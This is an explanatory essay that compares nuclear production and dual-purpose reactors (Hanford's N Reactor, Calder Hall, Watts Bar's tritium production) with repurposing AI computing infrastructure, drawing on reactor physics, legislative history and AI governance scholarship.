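# Nuclear reactors as a precedent for repurposing AI computing infrastructure, and where the comparison fails

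## How reactors make plutonium and how chips make AI models

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms in a controlled way, which gives off heat. The same process turns some of the uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. An AI data centre houses specialised computer chips that companies use to create and run AI models. As machines, the two have little in common. People who write about AI policy compare them because both have civilian and military uses, and because both depend on something physical that is hard to get. Reactors depend on uranium and plutonium, and data centres depend on advanced chips.

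The comparison implies that states and companies repurpose infrastructure they built or bought for something else, and that governments can control this by controlling the physical input, as they have tried to do with fissile material (material that can sustain a fast chain reaction, chiefly plutonium and highly enriched uranium). Nuclear history is relevant to both claims. Only one of the nine production reactors that the American government built at Hanford, Washington, to make material for weapons ever supplied electricity to the grid. The popular account, in which the bomb reactors of the 1940s became the power stations of the 1950s, is therefore wrong in an important respect.

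### From uranium to plutonium

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of an element that behave alike chemically but have nuclei of different weight. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235 and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A neutron that strikes a uranium-235 nucleus can split it into two lighter nuclei, a process called fission, which releases energy and a few more neutrons. If on average exactly one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus, the chain reaction holds steady, a state called critical. If more than one does, the reaction grows, slowly in a reactor that is starting up and almost instantly in a bomb.

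Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at high speed, but slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235. Most reactors therefore contain a moderator, a substance of light atoms that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The fuel a reactor needs depends on its moderator. A reactor that uses very pure graphite or heavy water can run on natural uranium. Ordinary water absorbs more neutrons, so a reactor that relies on it needs uranium with 2 to 5 per cent uranium-235, according to a 1995 US National Academies study on disposing of surplus weapons plutonium. This fuel cannot explode like a bomb, which needs a fast-neutron reaction in much more concentrated material.

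Uranium-238 seldom splits in such a reactor, but it does capture neutrons. A nucleus that captures one becomes uranium-239, which decays through neptunium-239 into plutonium-239 within days. Weapon designers want this isotope. Any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel makes some plutonium-239, whatever its purpose.

The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, however, the worse its plutonium becomes for weapons. Some plutonium-239 nuclei capture another neutron without splitting and become plutonium-240, which fissions spontaneously and releases neutrons. Those neutrons can start a bomb's chain reaction too early, so that the bomb "fizzles" with a fraction of its intended yield. Operators who want weapon-grade plutonium, which contains less than 7 per cent plutonium-240, therefore remove the fuel early. Engineers measure how much the fuel has been used by its burnup, the energy drawn from each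 tonne, in megawatt-days. The figures below come from *Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium 1996*, an inventory of bomb materials compiled for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Source of the plutonium | Typical burnup (megawatt-days per tonne) | Plutonium-239 | Plutonium-240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor run for weapons | 400 | 93.0% | 6.5% |
| British Magnox power reactor (gas-cooled, natural uranium) | 5,000 | 68.5% | 25.0% |
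| Canadian heavy-water power reactor | 7,500 | 66.6% | 26.6% |
| Pressurised water reactor, the commonest power type | 33,000 | 56.6% | 23.2% |

Power companies have a strong incentive to aim for the high burnups at the bottom of this table, since they get more electricity from the same fuel, while weapons programmes have a strong incentive to stay at the low burnups at the top. Some reactor designs let operators change fuel while the reactor runs, which makes it easier to remove some fuel early without losing electricity output.

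Plutonium below weapon grade can still be used in a bomb, although low burnup makes the bomb easier to design and more predictable. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a device containing plutonium below weapon grade. Even a fizzle is a large explosion. For the design that American scientists first tested in 1945, the National Academies put the worst case at about one kiloton, the equivalent of a thousand tonnes of TNT.

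Plutonium must be chemically separated from used reactor fuel before it can go into a bomb. The fuel is mostly uranium, with a small amount of plutonium and fission products so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control from behind shielding. The separation is called reprocessing. In the standard method, Purex, operators chop up the fuel, dissolve it in hot nitric acid, and use an organic solvent to separate the uranium and plutonium from the waste and then from each other. A modern plant loses less than 1 per cent of the plutonium. Reprocessing does not change the mix of isotopes, so it cannot make plutonium from fuel that stayed in the reactor too long more suitable for weapons.

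A country with a reactor cannot make a plutonium bomb unless it can also reprocess the used fuel to extract the plutonium. According to SIPRI, some countries seeking nuclear weapons preferred uranium partly because the plutonium route required both a reactor and a reprocessing plant out of inspectors' reach. Reprocessing is an obstacle, but not an enormous one. By the mid-1990s, 14 countries were known to have reprocessing plants. The National Academies pointed out that much of the cost of a commercial plant goes on purity, worker safety and clean emissions, where a secret weapons programme could accept lower standards.

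The uranium route needs no reactor. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, most often today by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in fast centrifuges so that the heavier molecules drift outwards, and repeating this over many stages. Power reactors generally need uranium with a few per cent uranium-235, while weapons need about 90 per cent. Most techniques that can reach the lower level can also reach the higher one, at further cost. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima used uranium enriched at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

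### From Chicago to Nagasaki

The first reactor, Chicago Pile 1, was a stack of graphite blocks embedded with lumps of uranium, built under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team withdrew the last control rod in stages until the reaction sustained itself, then let it run for less than five minutes. The pile had no cooling beyond the surrounding air and could not make plutonium in quantity, but it proved that a reactor could be built from natural uranium and graphite.

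X-10, an air-cooled reactor at Oak Ridge, followed in late 1943. Its main job was to supply irradiated uranium on which chemists could practise separation. In January 1944 the laboratory around it devoted 75 per cent of its effort to isolating plutonium and only 12 per cent to producing it. Writers often describe X-10 as the prototype for Hanford, but Du Pont, the chemical company that built both, was already objecting to this account in 1945. The dates support Du Pont, which settled the layout of X-10 and chose water cooling for Hanford on the same day in February 1943.

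At Hanford, the B reactor first went critical in September 1944, followed by D in December and F in February 1945. Each was a block of graphite about the size of a three-storey house, with 2,004 tubes running through it from front to back. Workers loaded uranium slugs in aluminium cans into the front of the tubes and pushed them out at the rear. Water from the Columbia River ran once through the tubes, sat in basins while some of its radioactivity decayed, and went back to the river. Each reactor was designed to produce 250 megawatts, all of it as heat that the river carried away.

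The rate at which such a reactor makes plutonium follows from a few physical constants:

- Splitting a gram of uranium-235 yields 0.95 megawatt-days of heat, so 250 megawatts for a day means splitting about 263 grams.
- Only about 85 per cent of the neutrons that uranium-235 absorbs cause it to split. The reactor therefore uses up about 310 grams a day.
- For each atom of fissile material that they use up, heavy-water reactors running on natural uranium make 0.7 to 0.8 of a new one. If the Hanford piles did about as well, each made between 217 and 248 grams of plutonium a day.

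That is somewhat under a gram per megawatt-day, consistent with the rule of thumb of "about a gram" that the physicists Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak give in *Megawatts and Megatons* (quoted in Milan's *Arithmetic of power and plutonium*). The first test device contained 13 pounds (just under 6 kilograms) of plutonium, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed it. One Hanford reactor at full power made that much in 24 to 28 days.

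The B Reactor reached its design power on 4 February 1945, but kilogram quantities of plutonium arrived at Los Alamos only between May and August. The National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium* gives a ratio of about 4,000 pounds of uranium to one pound of plutonium, so the 6 kilograms in a bomb core had to be extracted from about 24 tonnes of uranium slugs. The slugs had to stay in the reactor until they held enough plutonium to be worth dissolving, then cool, then go through the separation plant. The plutonium delivered by August was barely enough for the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July and the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August.

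Even in those months, Hanford diverted some of its neutrons to another product. The bomb's designers needed polonium for the part that starts the chain reaction, and asked for some of Hanford's neutrons to make it. By 1 May 1945, operators had loaded four of the D reactor's tubes with 264 slugs of bismuth, which turns into polonium under irradiation. Du Pont's technical manager, Crawford Greenewalt, objected in writing to the distraction, but the change required different slugs rather than a new reactor. The conversion time (from the decision to redirect to the first useful output) can be short when the new product uses the same resource as the old one, in this case neutrons.

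Generating electricity efficiently with a steam turbine requires steam at more than about 290°C, so a power reactor's fuel must withstand even higher temperatures for years. Production reactors didn't need such heat, and their designers kept them cooler because that was cheaper and safer. Touran (2020) writes in *Nuclear Reactor Development History* that these reactors "generated heat only as a nuisance". He traces the usual American power reactor to a different military programme, the pressurised water reactor that Captain Hyman Rickover's team developed for submarines. The first commercial nuclear power station in the United States, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, grew out of a cancelled project for an aircraft carrier's reactor. Civilian nuclear power therefore inherited a reactor design and engineering experience from the military, while Hanford's wartime reactors remained production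 reactors.

### Chips, training runs and weights

The AI models now in general use are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. A language model, for example, takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word or piece of a word (a token) that might come next. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and they start out random, so its output is gibberish at first.

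A training run is the long computation that gives the weights useful values. The chips take a batch of text, compute the model's prediction for each next token, and measure how far it was from the actual token. They then work backwards through the network to calculate how changing each weight would affect the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. They repeat this with new batches until they have processed the whole body of text, often trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on scored tasks, such as mathematics and programming problems.

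The amount of computing, or compute, is easy to estimate. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic, and reckon on about six for each weight and each token. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text thus needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work 40 per cent of the time, spending the rest mostly waiting for data. Ten thousand such chips would finish the run in about 17 days. The largest runs are many times bigger, but the calculation has the same form as the one for Hanford, dividing the quantity needed by the rate of work to get the time.

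Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, the example model takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Running the finished model is called inference. It needs only about two operations per weight for each token, because there is no error to trace back, but it continues for as long as people use the model. For a popular model, inference can eventually use more compute than training did.

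The same chips can be used both to train an AI model and to run it, which is called inference. Most descend from graphics processors, which engineers designed for video games but which also suit neural networks, because both tasks require vast numbers of simple multiplications that can run in parallel. Training needs better connections between chips, since thousands of them must exchange results continually, whereas inference can run on small groups. Still, once training ends, engineers can load new software and use the same chips to serve the model to customers. The chips perform the same arithmetic for civilian and military customers.

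People call chips dual-use because they have both civilian and military applications, but the term covers a wide range of cases. An enrichment plant is dual-use because its owner can raise the uranium's enrichment from 4 per cent to 90. A dual-purpose reactor makes weapons material and supplies electricity or heat at the same time. Low-enriched uranium is barely dual-use, since no one can make a bomb from it directly, though a country with an enrichment plant can save time by starting from it. The practical question is how much work it takes to get from one use to the other, and for a reactor that depends heavily on what its designers intended.

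### The comparison in politics and research

American officials have used the nuclear comparison mostly to argue for building advanced AI. In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended acquiring advanced AI through "a Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the wartime project that built Hanford. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

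Gibbons (2026) cites both in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a September 2026 article with a subtitle about how nuclear analogies steer AI policy off course. She still finds it helpful to compare the heads of AI companies to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, insofar as the comparison draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. But a launch kills directly, while the release of a model does its damage later, through what other people do with it. She quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of such a capability.

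"Manhattan Project 2" has another weakness as a guide to redirection. The original was a state weapons programme from the start, and the hopeful story told about it afterwards is of military technology turned to civilian use. Private companies built most of today's AI data centres for commercial customers, and the worry is mainly that these civilian facilities could be turned to military use. A precedent for that has to come from elsewhere in nuclear history, above all from reactors that one country supplied to another for peaceful use.

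Scholars have been more interested in control than in conversion. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. She sorts them under four problems: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. None of these headings covers converting plant from one use to another, but the idea of controlling a technology through its physical inputs appears repeatedly. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 study she summarises, argue that governments can control computing hardware because, unlike data or algorithms, it is tangible and comes from a concentrated supply chain. They also argue that the comparison between compute and uranium has limits. Another proposal, "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's 1953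 Atoms for Peace programme, would have a group of states regulate advanced AI at home, share the benefits widely, and withhold essential inputs from states that stay outside.

Critics of such proposals usually object that AI is software, that it changes quickly, that private firms lead it, and that governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but denies that they settle the matter. An analogy can supply concepts, such as deterrence, that help describe a new situation precisely, including how it differs from the old one. It can make bold proposals respectable, because statesmen once took equally bold ones seriously. It can also serve as a warning, by showing that a policy worked for nuclear material because of some property that chips lack.

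This is a good defence of studying the nuclear record, but it makes the analogy rather hard to refute, because no comparison can fail if similarities and differences both count as lessons. The two-part claim is easier to refute. Its first part is doubtful if redirection in the nuclear cases usually meant building a new plant, or took so many years that it hardly counts as redirection. Its second part is doubtful if the governments that held the uranium, the heavy water or the fuel contracts could not in practice stop a use they objected to.

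## Hanford's N Reactor, the American weapons reactor that also made electricity

N Reactor, the last of Hanford's nine reactors, was the only one that supplied electricity to the grid, and its designers had planned for this before construction began. The other eight gave off several times as much heat as all the civilian nuclear power stations in the country, and nearly all of it went into the Columbia River.

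### Why the first eight never ran a turbine

General Electric took over Hanford from Du Pont after the war and spent years raising the reactors' power. The figures below, in megawatts of heat, come mainly from Carlisle and Zenzen's *Supplying the Nuclear Arsenal*, the official history of the American production reactors.

| Reactor | Design power | Power in 1963 | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 250 | 1,940 | 1968 |
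| D | 250 | 2,005 | 1967 |
| F | 250 | 1,935 | 1965 |
| DR | 250 | 1,925 | 1964 |
| H | 250 | 1,955 | 1965 |
| C | 750 | 2,310 | 1969 |
| KW | 1,800 | 4,400 | 1970 |
| KE | 1,800 | 4,400 | 1971 |
| N | about 4,000 | 3,950 (in 1964) | 1987 |

By 1963 the eight older reactors were producing almost 21,000 megawatts of heat. All the country's commercial reactors together produced about 2,800.

That heat was hard to use because its temperature was too low. The hotter the river water got on its single pass through the tubes, the more often the uranium slugs split open and leaked radioactivity. Operators making plutonium therefore wanted to keep the water below its boiling point, which left it too cool to drive a turbine. At the two largest reactors, KE and KW, engineers drew off some heat through a loop of ethylene glycol to warm the buildings. Generating electricity would have required what was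 effectively a different reactor, with different fuel, piping and pressure.

By 1963 the government also had about as much plutonium as it needed. President Lyndon Johnson announced the first cuts in January 1964. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that owned the weapons plants and promoted civilian nuclear power, then closed the eight reactors one or two at a time until 1971. Each reactor supported as many as 400 jobs in a region with little other industry, so people looked hard for other uses for them. A study group from the Commission and General Electric considered electricity, other isotopes, testing and the training of reactor operators, and found all of these unworkable. The old reactors were little use for training because their physics, safety systems and control rooms were so unlike those of the new commercial plants.

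Du Pont ran five more production reactors, cooled with heavy water, at Savannah River in South Carolina. Twelve power companies there backed a study of converting one of them, R Reactor, to generate electricity. The engineers concluded that the conversion was feasible but too expensive, and the Commission ordered R closed before it received their final report.

The Commission's safety advisers also argued that national defence might justify some risk in making plutonium, but not in making products for civilian customers. A reactor used for that would have to meet civilian safety standards, and the production reactors did not. According to Carlisle and Zenzen, the Commission had "no real answer" to this. A change of purpose can therefore bring stricter rules, which an old machine may not meet even if it could do the new work.

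### What "convertible" meant

General Electric proposed a dual-purpose reactor for Hanford in 1953. The Commission had dropped the idea by 1955 because it clashed with Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace policy, which called for power reactors that America could export without also exporting the means to make bombs.

The company returned to the idea partly because of pollution. Burst fuel slugs were contaminating the Columbia, and the remedy was to circulate the cooling water in a closed loop instead of returning it to the river. The heat from a closed loop has to be carried away by something else, and if that is a second circuit of water, the water in the second circuit can be allowed to boil. Wilfrid Johnson, General Electric's manager at Hanford, gave this as the technical reason for the company's renewed interest.

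N Reactor kept the graphite block and horizontal tubes of its predecessors, but its fuel was clad in a zirconium alloy instead of aluminium. Pumps drove water through the tubes under enough pressure to keep it liquid above its normal boiling point. The hot water then flowed through twelve steam generators, where it heated separate, lower-pressure water through metal walls and turned it to steam. The pressurized water returned to the reactor, along with any debris from damaged fuel.

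The design was a compromise that made it fairly inefficient at generating electricity. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Hanford One* (2015), a history of the generating plant, gives the steam temperature as 339°F (171°C) when the reactor was also making plutonium and 422°F (217°C) when it ran for electricity alone. Both temperatures are far below the roughly 290°C that efficient generation requires. Carlisle and Zenzen put the reactor's cooling water at about 250°F, which is too cool to have made steam at either temperature. When producing both plutonium and electricity, N Reactor turned about 4,000 megawatts of heat into 800 of electricity, an efficiency of 20 per cent, compared with 30 to 34 per cent for commercial reactors at the time.

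*Public Law 85-162* (August 1957) gave the Commission $3 million to design a "large scale single or dual purpose reactor" for weapons material. The following year Congress authorised $145 million for a reactor of the "convertible type", after the Senate rejected an amendment that would have saved $25 million by removing the convertibility. Construction started in 1959.

"Convertible" meant that the reactor would produce steam fit for a turbine but would be built without one. At first it would make only plutonium, and the steam would go to condensers as waste. If Congress later agreed, adding generators would let the reactor make both plutonium and electricity. In a third phase, after a disarmament treaty or once the military had enough plutonium, it might make only electricity. The arrangement also let members of Congress who wanted plutonium but disliked government power stations vote for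 the reactor and put off the argument about electricity.

### The fight over who could sell the power

Americans had been arguing since the 1920s over whether the federal government should compete with private electricity companies, and N Reactor became part of that dispute. In 1961 the Kennedy administration asked for $95 million to build a generating plant at Hanford. The House of Representatives removed the money, and the Senate eventually gave way.

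The economic case depended too heavily on assumptions to settle the debate. Johnson had told the Commission that only the government could make these assumptions, such as what plutonium was worth and whether the power side should bear any of the reactor's cost. One consulting firm calculated how the $25 million for convertibility would affect the price of power under eighteen combinations of interest rates and operating periods. Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman who opposed the plan, polled 25 power experts with openly leading questions. About two-thirds replied that conversion would make no substantial contribution to civilian technology. Some complained that they could not judge because many of the reports were classified.

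Johnson also objected on practical grounds that plutonium production works best at steady output, whereas demand for electricity rises and falls. The reactor and turbine operators would therefore want different levels of output.

The solution came from the Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS), a group of 16 local utility districts, which offered in November 1961 to build the plant with its own borrowed money and buy the steam. Congress's accounting office ruled in July 1962 that Congress still had to vote on the plan, because about $25 million of extra equipment inside the reactor would materially change what it had authorised. The ruling appears in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Utility Proposal for Powerplant Addition to Hanford New Production Reactor* (1962), the record of hearings that the committee called within days.

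The House voted to forbid the deal and the Senate voted to allow it. Their compromise prohibited any sale of the energy, and directed the Commission to "withhold from beneficial use and dissipate" it, unless the Commission first found that the reactor as originally authorised would produce usable energy, that selling the energy could bring the Treasury a substantial return, and that the arrangement would improve national defence. President Kennedy signed the law on 26 September 1962. The Commission made all three findings the next morning and presented them that afternoon, at a hearing that the committee published as *Proposed Arrangements for Electric Generating Facilities at Hanford New Production Reactor* (1962).

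Under the contract, the Commission owned the reactor and WPPSS owned the generating plant, which stood on 13 acres that WPPSS leased for $1,000 in the first year and $10 a year after that. WPPSS also paid for any changes to the reactor that it requested. Its steam payments began at $100,000 a year and would total $3 million after seven years of joint operation, or $125 million after 24. WPPSS had to offer half the electricity to private buyers. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that markets power from the Columbia's dams, would take the output in exchange for power delivered elsewhere.

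The defence finding rested on the Commission's right to take the reactor back at any time. When the Commission did not need plutonium, WPPSS could lease the reactor and run it for electricity. The Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the committee that a reactor in use could return to plutonium production in "days", while one that had been shut down and had lost its staff would need perhaps two years. The Commission could not sell any steam without such a finding, so it had a motive to be optimistic. Still, the reasoning is plausible, and it means that generating electricity partly served to keep a weapons plant ready.

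N Reactor started up at the end of 1963. By then its expected cost had risen from $145 million to $205 million, and WPPSS borrowed another $122 million for the generating plant. The first of two turbines began feeding the grid on 8 April 1966, and the plant reached 800 megawatts that December. WPPSS said the plant, when running, supplied 35 per cent of the country's nuclear electricity. Even for a reactor designed from the outset to supply the steam, conversion took about three and a half years from Kennedy's signature to first power, or almost nine years from the 1957 design law.

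### Electricity without plutonium, and the end

The Commission shut N down in January 1967, weeks after the plant reached full output, because the military had most of the plutonium it needed. After protests from the region, it agreed in April to run the reactor for electricity alone. The White House budget office ordered a permanent closure in early 1971, but by April the government had backed down again and promised to keep the reactor running until July 1974. Customers who depended on the power had made the reactor harder to close, although they had no control over what it produced.

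WPPSS expected to take N over as an ordinary power station, but according to ANS Nuclear Cafe, studies found that a permanent conversion would be extremely expensive or impossible. Part of the reason, according to Carlisle and Zenzen, was that N could not meet commercial limits on radioactive releases to the river and lacked the full containment that commercial reactors needed. Its building would only limit the escape of radioactive gas and steam. N could run for electricity alone while the weapons agency operated it, but it could not become a civilian plant. In 1972 WPPSS decided to build a replacement, which it never finished.

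N kept running past 1974. In 1980, when the government wanted more plutonium to upgrade its weapons, it returned the reactor to joint production.

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 brought new attention to N's safety. Both reactors combined a graphite moderator with water cooling, although N's water was under pressure and Chernobyl's boiled inside the reactor. That December, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Chernobyl-Like Reactor in U.S. to Shut Down*. The Energy Department, which had inherited Hanford, stopped N around the new year for maintenance and safety work. By February 1988 the repairs were almost complete, but the department now preferred to mothball the reactor and save $150 million in the next year's operating costs, the same newspaper reported in *$70-Million Overhaul of Nuclear Reactor Nearly Done*. N never restarted. Workers sealed it in 2012, according to the Energy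 Department's *N Reactor* page.

### Where American power stations came from

No one ever built another reactor of N's type, and its design never reached the civilian nuclear power industry. The weapons side of the Atomic Energy Commission paid for the reactor, and the design was classified. Carlisle and Zenzen observe that the only transfer was steam, which went through a pipe in the fence between the restricted site and the generating plant.

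The pressurised water reactor came instead from Rickover's naval programme. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, describe how the Eisenhower administration dropped a planned aircraft carrier reactor because it would cost too much. Westinghouse had already begun work on it, and the Commission proposed to remove the naval features and build a power station from the rest. It gave the project to Rickover's staff as the quickest way to get a full-scale plant. Duquesne Light, a Pittsburgh utility, offered a site at Shippingport, paid for the turbines, agreed to run the station and contributed to the cost of the reactor, which the government owned. The N Reactor's backers later divided ownership in much the same way.

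The Commission chose this design despite poor forecasts of its long-term economics. According to Davis (2014), in *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*, the Commission picked five reactor types for development from about 80 ideas. It judged the pressurised water reactor among the readiest for large-scale testing but ranked it last for long-term economics. A congressional report of March 1954 gave it "a poor long-term prospect for producing low-cost atomic power". Years of naval work on the design probably influenced the choice more than these forecasts did.

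At Shippingport, engineers reused the design of a ship's reactor to build a new one, which took about four years from the decision in 1953. The N project reused an existing reactor, and adding turbines to it took nearly as long. The Navy could keep using its reactor designs no matter how many civilian plants companies built from them, but every choice about N's fuel and operating temperature traded plutonium for the military against electricity.

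Skills and suppliers also moved from the Navy's reactor program to projects other than Shippingport. Westinghouse went on to build the Yankee Rowe power station in Massachusetts. General Electric had designed submarine reactors for the Navy, and Carlisle and Zenzen suggest that this experience shaped the careful advance planning of N Reactor. But the industry did not grow entirely out of naval work. General Electric also sold boiling water reactors, the other main American type, which came from experiments at Argonne National Laboratory.

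Reusing a reactor design can also fail. Du Pont tried to adapt its Savannah River design for heavy-water power stations, and spent about $8 million and seven years on a test reactor. The Commission abandoned the programme about a year after the reactor was finished, because Westinghouse and General Electric were already selling reactors cooled with ordinary water.

Moving an AI chip from one job to another reuses a machine, so the N Reactor is a closer American precedent for it than Shippingport. Shippingport is the better precedent for a company that learns from military work and then builds something new for civilian customers.

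### Tritium for warheads from a civilian plant

A descendant of the naval design now helps supply American nuclear weapons. The Watts Bar plant in Tennessee has two Westinghouse pressurised water reactors, each generating about 1,100 megawatts of electricity, and belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. Since its sixth fuel cycle, Unit 1 has also made tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts a warhead's yield. Half of any stock of tritium decays in 12.3 years, so the military needs a continuing supply even if it builds no new warheads. Plutonium-239, with a half-life of about 24,000 years, decays too slowly to need this replenishment.

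Watts Bar can make tritium without being rebuilt. Operators of such reactors normally insert rods that absorb surplus neutrons. At Watts Bar, they replace some of these with rods containing lithium, which turns into tritium when it absorbs a neutron. Workers load the rods at one refuelling and remove them at the next, a TVA spokesperson told Salem (2024) in *TVA Watts Bar 1 began scheduled outage, removed irradiated TPBAR*. The reactor generates electricity during the fuel cycle in between, which lasts about 18 months. Like the polonium that Hanford made in 1945, the tritium is made with neutrons that the reactor already produces.

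The rods then go to Savannah River, where workers break them open, heat them to release the tritium, and load it into containers for warheads, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the weapons stockpile. The NNSA also supplies Unit 1 with low-enriched fuel, which it makes by diluting highly enriched uranium, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA, TVA Forge New Interagency Agreement on Uranium for Tritium Production*. Watts Bar is weak evidence that a government could easily redirect a private company's reactor, because its owner is a federal body, the weapons agency provides both the fuel and the extraction plant, and the product is not fissile material.

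Tritium production at Watts Bar is growing. ExchangeMonitor's *Watts Bar 2 to Start Weapons Tritium Production* (2020) reported that Unit 2 joined in late 2020. The NNSA has since counted a record 13 tritium extractions in nine months across the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. WIVK's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Marks 30 Years* (2026) reported that the station reached 30 years of operation in August 2026. The programme's schedule called for 1,824 tritium rods in Unit 1 from spring 2026 and 1,920 in Unit 2 from that autumn, up from 1,728 in Unit 2's previous cycle.

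## Calder Hall, built to make plutonium and power together

Britain wasted the heat from its first plutonium reactors but designed the next ones to generate electricity as well. Calder Hall, in Cumbria in north-west England, began supplying the national grid in 1956, ten years before Hanford's N Reactor first supplied the American grid. Its four reactors made weapons plutonium and electricity from the same fuel, and the operators could favour one product over the other by changing how long the fuel stayed in the reactor.

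### A reactor that needed no scarce materials

The British government decided in January 1947 to build nuclear weapons. The McMahon Act of 1946 had limited its access to American nuclear technology, and it had neither an enrichment plant nor a ready supply of heavy water. Its reactors therefore had to use natural uranium as fuel and graphite as the moderator. Engineers first built two air-cooled reactors, the Windscale Piles, which supplied the early weapons programme with plutonium and wasted their heat.

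The piles could not make enough plutonium, so in March 1953 the government decided to build Calder Hall a few hundred metres away. Harwell, its atomic research laboratory, designed the plant under the code name PIPPA, which stood for "Pressurised Pile Producing Industrial Power and Plutonium" (Rushton and Lee, 2020, *Co-Generation in the Early Days of Nuclear Power*). Pressurised carbon dioxide carried heat from the graphite core to make steam, then returned to the core. This closed circuit let engineers recover heat at a useful temperature and pressure, as EBSCO's *First Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Opens* explains. The uranium rods sat in cans of a magnesium alloy called Magnox, short for "magnesium non-oxidising". The name came to cover all 26 British power reactors of this type.

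The designers changed the balance between plutonium and electricity at the design stage. The Harwell version favoured electricity and was meant to turn 25 per cent of the reactor's heat into power. Because the government wanted Calder Hall mainly for plutonium, engineers altered the design, and the efficiency fell to 19.8 per cent, almost the same as N Reactor's. The plant needed no conversion after its first reactor started up in June 1956. The project took about three and a half years from decision to first power, as long as the Americans later needed just to add turbines to N Reactor.

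By 1959 all four Calder Hall reactors were on the grid, and the Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran both the civil and military programmes, was starting up four near-copies at Chapelcross in southern Scotland. Besides plutonium and electricity, Calder Hall supplied steam to the reprocessing plant next door and made cobalt-60 for hospitals. Chapelcross later made tritium for warheads.

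### The same fuel for a shorter time

In the early years the operators changed the fuel twice a year, at a burnup of 400 to 600 megawatt-days per tonne, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Development in the United Kingdom*. *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium Used in the U.S.* (Jones, 2013) estimates that the fuel stayed in for about a year, with an average burnup of 500 megawatt-days per tonne and a maximum of 1,000. Either schedule produces weapon-grade plutonium, which Britain defines as containing up to 8 per cent plutonium-240 and the United States defines as containing up to 7 per cent.

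The Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations of England and Wales, wanted high burnup instead. For the larger reactors of the same type it was building, engineers expected a burnup of 3,000 and hoped for 5,000, which they eventually achieved.

The table shows how much fuel each schedule would need at Calder Hall. The burnup and plutonium figures come from Jones. The last column is calculated from each reactor's heat output, which Ko and Shin's *An Analysis of Magnox Type Gas-cooled Reactors Using Calder Hall Reactor* gives as 182 megawatts.

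| Schedule | Burnup (megawatt-days per tonne) | Plutonium-240 | Uranium for one reactor in a year at full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 500 | 4.5% | 133 tonnes |
| Civil, as first expected | 3,000 | 17% | 22 tonnes |
| Civil, as later achieved | 5,000 | 25% | 13 tonnes |

Each reactor held 120 tonnes of fuel. On the military schedule, operators would have replaced more than a full load every year, while on a civil schedule a load would have lasted five to nine years. The military schedule took six to ten times as much fuel to produce the same electricity, and workers had to manufacture, load, unload and reprocess all of it. Ko and Shin estimate that each reactor on this schedule yielded 30 to 42 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to seven bombs like those of 1945.

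The Atomic Energy Authority switched between the two schedules as the military's needs changed. When the weapons programme did not need plutonium, the Authority ran Calder Hall and Chapelcross for electricity and kept them as a military reserve. Operators could also run both schedules at once in different parts of the core, because a fuelling machine on top of the reactor could reach each channel separately.

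This redirection required no building work, but it still took time. Fresh fuel spent up to a year in the reactor and then about 100 days cooling before workers could reprocess it. Operators could turn military fuel into civil fuel by leaving it in longer, but they could not make weapon-grade plutonium from fuel that had already stayed in too long. A company that switches its chips from training AI models to running them for customers also keeps the machine and changes the schedule, but unlike that fuel, the chips can still be used for training.

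### The civil stations as insurance

In June 1958 the Paymaster-General, Reginald Maudling, told the House of Commons that the electricity board had agreed to "a small modification" at Hinkley Point and the next two stations, which would let the government extract plutonium for weapons "should the need arise". Roy Mason, a Labour member, called the change "a disgusting imposition" on a peaceful programme (Hansard, 1958). Ministers presented it as insurance in case the eight reactors at Calder Hall and Chapelcross could not make enough plutonium (Hansard, 1958).

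Another Labour member, Arthur Palmer, forced a fuller explanation in a debate on 11 July, also recorded in Hansard (1958). Palmer quoted the 1955 plan, in which the government had assumed that all the plutonium from these stations would go to civil uses. Sir Ian Horobin, the junior minister for power, replied that the reactors and their fuel would be exactly the same. The only question was whether to install enough machinery "to handle a greater number of slugs and take them out more quickly", which would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of a station. Hunterston in Scotland needed no change, while Berkeley and Bradwell were too far advanced to modify.

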